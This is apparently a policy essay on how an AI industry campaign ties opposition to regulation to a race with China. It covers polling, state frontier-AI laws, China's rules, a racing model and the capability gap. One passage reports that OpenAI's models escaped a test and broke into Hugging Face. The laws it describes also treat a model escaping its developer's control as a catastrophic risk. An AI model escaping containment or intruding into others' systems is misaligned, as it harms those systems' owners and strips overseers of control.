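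The warning about China turns a question about AI companies into a choice between two countries. Most Americans do not trust AI companies, but most would presumably still rather see America win than China. Criticism of the industry then starts to look like help for a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American policymakers and industry leaders use an "arms race frame" to resist domestic regulation. The influencer script applies the same frame to family life and does not mention regulation.

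A warning about China can also reach people who know little about AI. In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, those more familiar with AI thought US leadership in it more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND attributes this worry to people's views of China in general. Americans already see China as the greatest external threat to their country, according to the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025).

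Each message makes up for a weakness in the other. Followers who hear only praise can easily conclude that a useful product still needs rules. If they hear only that AI could spy on their children and take their jobs, they may become more afraid of all AI, including American AI. Once they think of American AI as a harmless household tool, they are more likely to associate the danger with China. This would explain why the praise came first, but it is an inference, because the published parts of the briefing document don't discuss the order.

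The campaign's first audience was a difficult one for this message. Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of the adults it surveyed called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI. The figure was 36 percent among women and 50 percent among men, and 34 percent among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, compared with 54 percent on the Republican side. Among adults under 30, it was 26 percent. Young people are also less hostile to China. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, found that 82 percent of Gen Z considered the past 25 years of US-China relations more good than bad for the US.

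Women are also warier of AI itself. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 percent of women said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of men. Left-leaning women therefore probably have more doubts about AI than most Americans and care less about leading the world in it. Build American AI may have chosen them because their views could change the most. A script about children and jobs instead of national power would also make sense for this audience.

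### What polls show about China, rules and speed

Polls show very high or fairly modest concern about China, depending on the question. Large majorities are worried when pollsters ask about a Chinese lead by itself. RAND found that 72 percent rated their concern at 6 or more out of 10, and in TechNet's poll 69 percent were very or somewhat concerned that adversaries like China could be winning.

Competition with China ranks lower when people also rate other aims. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is based on a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent of whom thought AI was developing too quickly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about half gave that rating to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to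 competing with China. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control and workers but differed over competition with other countries. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants stronger copyright protection.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said it had done too little.

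These results could be shallow if people wanted rules only when the rules had no downside, so several pollsters included one in their questions. Gallup, in a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US technological competition, used slower development, as did Quinnipiac. Two other polls used a loss of ground to China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported one for Fox News, and Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported one by the polling firm Change Research.

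| Poll | Respondents | Possible price of caution | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Not staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Losing the US lead to China | Majority | Minority |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Slower development | 86% | 9% |

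A majority still favored caution in both polls that mentioned China. The share choosing speed was about twice as high in the Fox News poll as in Gallup's, but naming China may not be the reason. Gallup recorded 11 percent as unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a side. The wording also differed. Gallup asked about keeping safety and data security rules, while Fox News asked about a "careful approach", which a company could follow voluntarily.

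Many voters still care about the rivalry with China. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's progress, but a majority also wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz concludes that voters hold both aims and that most choose safety when they can't have both. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors a more cautious approach to AI, offered an option that combined the two. According to Time, 50 percent wanted the US to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and prevent any country from building very powerful AI, while 23 percent wanted to build it as fast as possible to outpace China.

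Polls about state AI laws appear to contradict each other. When TechNet asked voters to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies, 71 percent preferred the national one. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in an opt-in online panel and found that only 16 percent favored barring states from regulating AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 70 percent of 1,022 voters opposed such a ban. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition against the ban, and its poll statement mentioned the loss of protections for children.

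The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. TechNet didn't give respondents the option of keeping state laws for the time being. The AI Policy Institute did, and half of its respondents chose to let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Another 20 percent would let states continue indefinitely. The institute combines these groups to report that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. It could equally have added the half who would wait for Congress to the 16 percent who would bar states now, and reported that two thirds accept an end to state rules at some point. Many people apparently like the idea of a national rule but don't want to stop the states before there is one.

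### Experiments with messages about China

No published experiment appears to have tested Build American AI's message or measured whether a warning about China changes support for regulating AI. The closest, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, is about eight years old and addresses a related question. Researchers told every respondent that an AI arms race was beginning between the US and China. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. In one, a senior National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two contained a warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. All respondents then rated a proposal to spend more on military AI and another to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

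The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either rating. Only the version quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27 percent. This is some evidence against assuming that a patriotic message will work. But even the people who read no article had heard about the arms race, so the experiment could show only the effect of an additional argument, not the effect of bringing up China in the first place. Participants also answered questions about weapons and diplomacy, and opinions on domestic safety rules might respond differently.

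TechNet's poll is closer in subject but much weaker as a test. The pollsters asked about national and state policy twice. In between, respondents considered about a dozen questions and statements on how differing state laws could harm start-ups, jobs and national security, including by making it harder to beat China. Support for a single national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent, a net gain of 82 people out of 1,978, which is small after so much one-sided material. No comparison group skipped the statements, so the gain could have come from the points about start-ups rather than China, or just from answering the same question again. Even before their first answer, respondents had considered whether China could be winning and whether a national standard would keep the US competitive, so that answer wasn't a clean starting point.

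TechNet also overstates one result in its summary. It reports that 68 percent think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but respondents agreed with a statement about "national security standards", which few people would expect a local government to set.

America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling effort, put the argument more forcefully. It told respondents that slowing AI in the US could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid AI development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Pluralities of both political groups it studies chose China. The project concluded that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, but acknowledged that 66 percent still preferred to limit rapid development. Evidently, people can see China leading as the greater danger and still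 support limits.

There is better evidence on how voters react to the policy itself. Toscano and Stone randomly varied what they told respondents about a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties did better when they supported making AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican-aligned voters nationally were fairly neutral about a candidate who favored limiting state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly inclined to turn against one. The experiment did not include an argument about China, so it can't show whether one would have changed the result. It does suggest that naming the policy is politically damaging, and a script about Team USA avoids naming it.

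### Five explanations for the pairing

No public document records why Build American AI joined the two messages. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

There is some evidence that people in the industry sincerely believe in the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Andreessen called China winning global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in a 2023 essay, two years before he gave money to Leading the Future. The article also describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, ran the day after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". People in the industry have thus taken this position publicly for years, but it is harder to know whether they would take it with no money at stake, and Andreessen's essay was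 itself an argument against AI safety regulation. Sincere belief also doesn't explain the script very well, because someone who feared Chinese global dominance would be unlikely to choose children's data and American jobs as the main examples of the threat.

Build American AI may have chosen China as a subject because it appeals to voters in both parties. The briefing document shows that the group wanted left-leaning audiences, and Leading the Future spends money on candidates of both parties, but the motive for choosing China is an inference, and polls give it mixed support. The AI Policy Institute found that 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans supported keeping AI from US adversaries, but leading the world in AI matters much more to Republicans. A message about keeping data away from China should therefore appeal more across party lines than one about winning a race, and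 the script uses both. Talk of a race may still suit many voters if it doesn't sound like a call for conflict. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a poll of 1,000 voters for Third Way, a center-left think tank.

Even among Republicans, concern about China doesn't rule out support for strong government powers over AI safety. In *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a Morning Consult survey for ARI, a group that favors regulation, 81 percent of 750 Republican voters said they would let the federal government delay an AI system that experts considered a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

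The campaign may also have wanted to move the conversation away from subjects that hurt the industry. Axios reported that in April 2026, advocacy groups urging Democrats to reject Leading the Future's support listed what Americans feared from AI, including rising costs, harm to children, threats to jobs and the power of a few technology companies. The script mentions two of these fears, children and jobs, and presents China as the source of both. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 percent of the public worried that the government had no plan to manage the displacement of entire industries, so blaming job losses on a foreign rival would suit American companies. The SM4 staffer's remarks to Wired establish that the client wanted to turn public debate toward China. Nobody involved has said that the client also wanted to turn it away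 from American companies, so that motive is an inference.

At least one poll suggests that changing the subject to China doesn't rescue an unpopular project. The Center Square's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* reported a June 2026 poll in which 54 percent of registered voters said building more data centers was not worth the strain on local electricity and water, while 29 percent said the data centers were important for national security and competing with China.

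Commercial competition is the explanation with the least direct support. Chinese models are often cheap, some are free to download, and DeepSeek's success in American app stores showed that users will switch. American AI companies therefore have an interest in making customers uneasy about Chinese models. But the script names no Chinese product and includes no call to avoid one, which would be strange in an advertisement meant to win back customers. The network's backers may not all share this interest either. OpenAI loses revenue when a business chooses a cheaper Chinese model, but a venture capital firm may own start-ups that save money by using one.

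Preparation for a federal bill is the explanation with the most documentary support, at least as an aim of the organization. Axios reported that Build American AI's stated purpose from the start was to promote the industry's legislative agenda in Congress. The two heads of Leading the Future present light regulation as crucial in the race against China, and the sign-up ads used both themes. A questionnaire from TechNet, a different industry group, connects China and state AI laws in a single sentence, and 67 percent of respondents said they were concerned that a "fragmented system" of state laws would make it harder to beat China.

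No document shows that anyone planned the influencer posts with a particular bill in mind. The posts don't mention legislation, which would fit a campaign to create worry about China first and ask for a law later, but would also fit ordinary image advertising for the industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's heads, told CNBC that the group wants a broad national framework and denied that it opposes state laws, pointing to its support for New York's RAISE Act. A group can support a state law and still want Congress to replace it later, so his answer doesn't settle whether the China posts were part of an effort to replace state laws.

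## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

The influencer scripts leave out regulation, but the people behind the campaign and their allies in Washington have connected it to China openly since at least March 2025. Their claim, the race argument, is that the US must limit AI regulation because it would otherwise lose its lead. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage in economic and military power.
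2. China is close enough behind that a modest delay could cost the US its lead.
3. Regulation slows American developers, and a patchwork of differing state laws slows them more than one set of rules would.
4. China doesn't put a comparable burden on its own developers.
5. The US should therefore keep regulation light and replace state AI laws with one national standard.

If the American lead is only a few months, losing a few weeks at every release could be serious. The loss would be worse if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because an early delay would then delay every later system. But the argument depends on the difference between the two countries' delays. Rules that delayed American developers by one month and Chinese developers by two would lengthen the American lead.

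The last step combines two separate recommendations, since a single national standard could be strict. Neither follows from the first four steps unless the harm from losing ground to China exceeds the harm the rules would prevent. People who make the race argument often take that for granted.

### The people who have made it

OpenAI gave one of the most detailed versions of this argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. In the company's submission, Lehane (2025) listed four Chinese advantages. Two are unrelated to American law: China's authoritarian government can marshal resources quickly, and it can press countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure program to adopt Chinese AI. The other two are regulatory and copyright "arbitrage", his term for Chinese developers gaining by escaping rules that bind Americans. He argued that state AI laws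 are easier to enforce against US-based companies, so those companies would bear most of the compliance costs.

Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government and receive benefits including protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. His only example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

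He used the same reasoning to defend training AI on copyrighted work. He wrote that Chinese developers probably already have the same data, so limits would hold back American labs while doing little for the creators. This kind of argument can be made against almost any rule that burdens an American company, and how much weight it deserves depends on the size of the burden.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, brought the argument to Congress. The committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a 2025 paper on his plan to offer federal money to states that paused enforcement of their AI rules, warns that the US could cede its dominance to China unless Congress acts soon. In *ICYMI*, an op-ed that September, Cruz cited the internet as a precedent. Thirty years ago Congress kept states from taxing it and regulated it lightly, and American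 companies came to dominate. That is one favorable case, and it doesn't show how much of that success came from light regulation rather than from American capital, universities and a large home market. Cruz also argued that criminal, liability and consumer protection laws already cover AI, which would make most state AI laws unnecessary even without competition from China.

The Trump administration adopted the argument, with some qualifications, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The official summary page, *AI Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The full plan, reproduced as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding. But it also says the federal government should not interfere with states'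 right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and recommends more research and testing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the plan in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. It went further on state laws, urging Congress to take up preemption because more than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending.

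Leading the Future used the argument from its first day. In its launch statement, reprinted by Georgia CEO, it objected to policies that would help China and to "unduly constraining or delaying AI development." Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the group's positions would mostly match those of David Sacks at the White House. According to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said of AI that "this is also a race with China" and that with the wrong policies the US could lose its economic strength and national security.

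By early 2026, Build American AI's sign-up ads had brought the argument to the public. In May, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future promised a national framework that "wins the race against China" and protects children, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Neither Lehane's case for preemption nor Cruz's paper and op-ed includes an estimate of how much time or money a developer loses because of a state law. The number of pending bills is a poor substitute for that estimate, since most bills never pass and many that mention AI have nothing to do with training advanced models.

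### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the obvious laws to test this argument against, because they apply to the companies that are supposed to be racing China. Both define a frontier developer by the computing power used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

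Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no existing model reaches the computing threshold, which contradicts that estimate because a company without such a model isn't a frontier developer. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the bill, names OpenAI and xAI as companies publicly known to have trained models with that much computing power. It cites experts who estimate that such a training run costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than an early-stage start-up could afford.

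Both laws address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Neither law covers ordinary harms such as bad medical advice or biased hiring tools.

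*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The other duties differ somewhat. New York's registration rules are in the act's section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
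|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly; publish and justify major changes within 30 days | Same |
| Transparency report on a new model | Publish before or at release | Same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models (large developers) | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary every three months |
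| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel | No provision |
| Registration (large developers) | None | File ownership and contact details every two years; pay a share of the state's costs |
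| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company decides what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the means to check. Neither state requires an official to approve a model before release. New York bars large developers from operating there without a current registration, but the registration form covers the company's owners and offices, not the safety of its models.

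### How much the laws slow a developer

The costs should weigh most on a company with just over $500 million in revenue that is about to release its first covered model, because it is the smallest company that would have the full set of duties.

The only published estimate of the RAISE Act's paperwork comes from a critic of the law. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee. The June 2025 version he used still required regular outside audits and five years of detailed testing records, so it was probably more demanding than the final law.

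If an hour of legal and technical work costs $200, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. The language models may well have been wrong. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, which explains the method, Rinehart calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". But even if the true figure were ten times the highest estimate, it would be about $5.6 million, or a year's work for 14 people. That expense would be noticeable but still well below the cost of training the model.

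Time matters more than money in a race, and the reporting requirements directly add almost no delay. The company can write its transparency report while it tests the model and publish it on release day in the technical documentation that developers usually issue anyway. An incident report is due after something has gone wrong, when delaying the next release may be sensible regardless of the law.

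The indirect burden is harder to measure. Both states can fine a company for breaking its own framework. If a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test, it must do so even when a competitor is about to release something better, unless it publishes a weaker framework and a justification, which would be embarrassing. The laws therefore make it harder to drop a safety promise under pressure, which is roughly their purpose and also roughly what people who make the race argument warn against. They also give companies a reason to promise less.

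So far the companies seem to have published more detail without accepting very tight limits on what they do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a group that favors strict regulation, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. California's legislators had noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A law that mostly requires what those companies already do can't slow them much, though it may not make them much safer either.

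Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for a tougher law if it considered SB 53 a serious handicap against China, although it also needed to repair its reputation that month.

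### Many states and smaller companies

The industry replies that more laws will follow the two mild ones, and that the burden comes from all of them combined. In 2025 Meta argued for preemption, saying that fragmented state laws could make compliance difficult and hinder innovation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

If all fifty states passed laws as costly as Rinehart's highest estimate, and no work done for one state could be reused in another, the company in the example would need about 140,000 hours in the first year. That is the work of 70 full-time employees and would cost $28 million, or 5.6 percent of the company's revenue. This could hurt the company, but the same cost would be minor for one with tens of billions in revenue.

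This calculation is weak because it assumes that no work can be reused. A framework written for California also satisfies New York. Incident reports in both states cover the same four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's own use of the model. A developer can prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes Illinois's law as also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they converge on methods and differ more on which companies and models they cover.

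Under both laws, if the federal government adopts an equivalent incident-reporting standard, state officials may also let developers meet their state duties by following it. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so its drafters evidently accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within their own state.

The reply is more convincing as a forecast. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the act "another unique state standard" and notes that New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated enforcement team in November. Moses recounts that Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations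 on mandatory outside verification, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown switches. Two states could easily design those measures differently, and while a company can send the same report to two offices, it can't easily build two incompatible shutdown systems into one model.

Cruz adds that only "Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists" can cope with a patchwork. This doesn't describe the frontier laws well. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, because the law counts only the computing power the start-up itself used in training. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework, but it has to publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights.

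Cruz's point applies better to other state laws. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, covers businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. A small software company selling in many states could face several such laws, which is a good reason for Congress to consider a common rule for these products. That concern has less to do with China, because delaying a hiring tool in Colorado by a few months is unlikely to affect which country trains the most capable model.

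Lehane's point about arbitrage is partly right. Neither law exempts foreign companies, but American developers are more exposed to enforcement. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, so a large Chinese company such as Alibaba would have the same duties if it trained a big enough model and the law reached its business in the state. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and anyone can download an openly published Chinese model.

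### China's rules for its own developers

China regulated chatbots before any American state regulated frontier models. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar generated media, followed in January 2023.

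China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and protect personal information. The services' output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to undermine the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

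In practice this registration works much like a license. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had cleared the first group of services. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no comparable wait on American developers.

A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment in detail. A provider should have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers should be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of them. The provider shouldn't use a training source if more than 5 percent of its material is illegal or harmful. These requirements are more specific than anything in SB 53, which lets companies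 choose their own tests.

China has kept adding AI rules. Since September 1, 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for the labels. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules and safety supervision. In December 2025, the regulator proposed rules for AI companions, including a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

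So the claim that China leaves its developers unburdened is false as stated. It is also hard to reconcile with Lehane's submission, which describes DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and subject to government demands for its users' data.

A good reply, however, is that the Chinese rules mostly serve political control and don't slow the work that matters in a race. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab can train a model of any size, use it internally and sell it abroad without going through the domestic chatbot process. Teaching a finished model to avoid politically sensitive subjects probably takes much less effort than training it. China has also published an AI safety framework that discusses loss of control over AI and its misuse to make weapons, but the framework is voluntary, while SB 53 is binding on developers.

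Chinese regulators also adjust rules that threaten growth. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version requires them only to take effective steps to improve the data. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such laws offer the Chinese public little protection and signal support for the industry. In her view, this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk of accidents later.

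Selective enforcement also hurts Chinese companies. In 2022 the same regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, after an investigation that began within days of its New York share listing. In California, the fine for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, and the state has to win in court first. A Chinese developer may be treated leniently for years and then lose its product because the political mood changes, which must make some investments harder to justify.

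A more accurate version of the fourth premise would be that China regulates chatbot output to its public much more heavily than the US does, but regulates the training of advanced models for catastrophic risk less than California does. That version still gives the race argument some support. How much depends again on the cost of complying with California's rules, which the evidence so far suggests is low.

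### Whether racing itself makes AI less safe

Some critics accept that there is a race but argue that racing is itself the danger, because it gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

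A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every one of *n* teams settles on the same safety level:

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

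With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. With two teams, it drops to zero if their enmity halves, because neither then thinks it worth risking a disaster to stop the other. It also drops to zero if *μ* doubles, because the race then depends on raw capability and skimping on safety gains little.

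The outcome is worse when both teams can see each other's capability, because the leader can then take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. In the two-team case with full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so disaster occurs two times out of three.

The model leaves out a great deal. It has a single finish line and a single decision, whereas real developers release many AI systems and learn from each one. It treats safety only as a disadvantage, although customers also want systems that follow instructions reliably. The numbers are illustrations and can't be read as forecasts about the US and China. But the model does show how talk of a race could itself be harmful. If officials come to see a Chinese victory as equal to a catastrophe, the enmity term goes up, and so does the risk that each side will accept. Cruz describes something close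 to this when he warns of a world order of surveillance and coercion.

The usual reply is that China will not slow down just because the US does, so American restraint would only change who wins. The model partly supports this. Suppose the US leads by 0.2 under full enmity and both sides know it. Without regulation, the American developer chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If an American law forces that level up to 0.3, the Chinese developer can win with a level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises above 90 percent.

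If American law required a stricter safety level of 0.5, the US would also lose the race, but the Chinese developer could then win with a level of almost 0.3, and the chance of disaster would fall to a little over 70 percent. If a rule required complete safety in both countries, the US would keep its lead and there would be no disaster. A rule for the US alone that required a level of 0.2 or less would change nothing, because the US can already be that safe without losing the race.

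The race argument is therefore a sound objection to rules that bind only the United States and impose a burden greater than the lead is worth. It is weak against rules that impose little burden, as SB 53 seems to, and it doesn't apply to rules that both countries accept. It is uncertain whether China would accept any, and checking its compliance would be difficult. The argument would apply much more strongly to an American ban on training larger models while China continued to train them.

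### Rivalry with China as a reason to regulate

Supporters of regulation such as Public First and Anthropic also treat China as a rival, and some people cite the rivalry as a reason for domestic rules. In *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry*, Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, argues that weak rules at home are themselves a security problem. She accepts that China exploits American technology but considers measures aimed only at China too narrow. For example, the limits on selling Americans' sensitive data to Chinese buyers leave a large domestic trade in place. Chinese intelligence could be the last of ten buyers in a chain, hidden behind layers of companies registered abroad. A general privacy law would reduce the supply for every buyer. She makes a similar case about venture capital. American firms don't have to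 disclose publicly whose money they invest, which makes it harder to trace funds that reach companies working for China's military.

Her examples concern data and investment, so they don't show that frontier safety laws help against China. The best argument that they do is probably that they could help prevent theft. A Chinese group that stole the files of an unreleased American model would immediately have what took its developer months and a great deal of money to build. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect those files, and it lets California share incident reports with the federal government. It doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company with poor defenses could comply by describing them accurately. Someone who mainly wanted to keep the American lead would have reason to want that part of the law to be stricter.

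## How far behind China is, and the fight over selling it chips

Whether the United States could lose its lead in AI because of a delay depends partly on how long that lead is. Most of the careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary with the tests and the method for turning scores into months, and they leave out price and popularity, where China is doing better.

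### Measuring the gap in months

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

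CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates a capability *θ* for every model and a difficulty *δ* for every task. The probability that a model solves a task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. The eight-month gap is measured from the previous August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the American model closest to DeepSeek V4's level.

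DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, and the difference seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can end up in training data, so the private test is probably the better guide. But outsiders can't check it, and CAISI is part of a government that wants the US to lead. In CAISI's favor, it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result.

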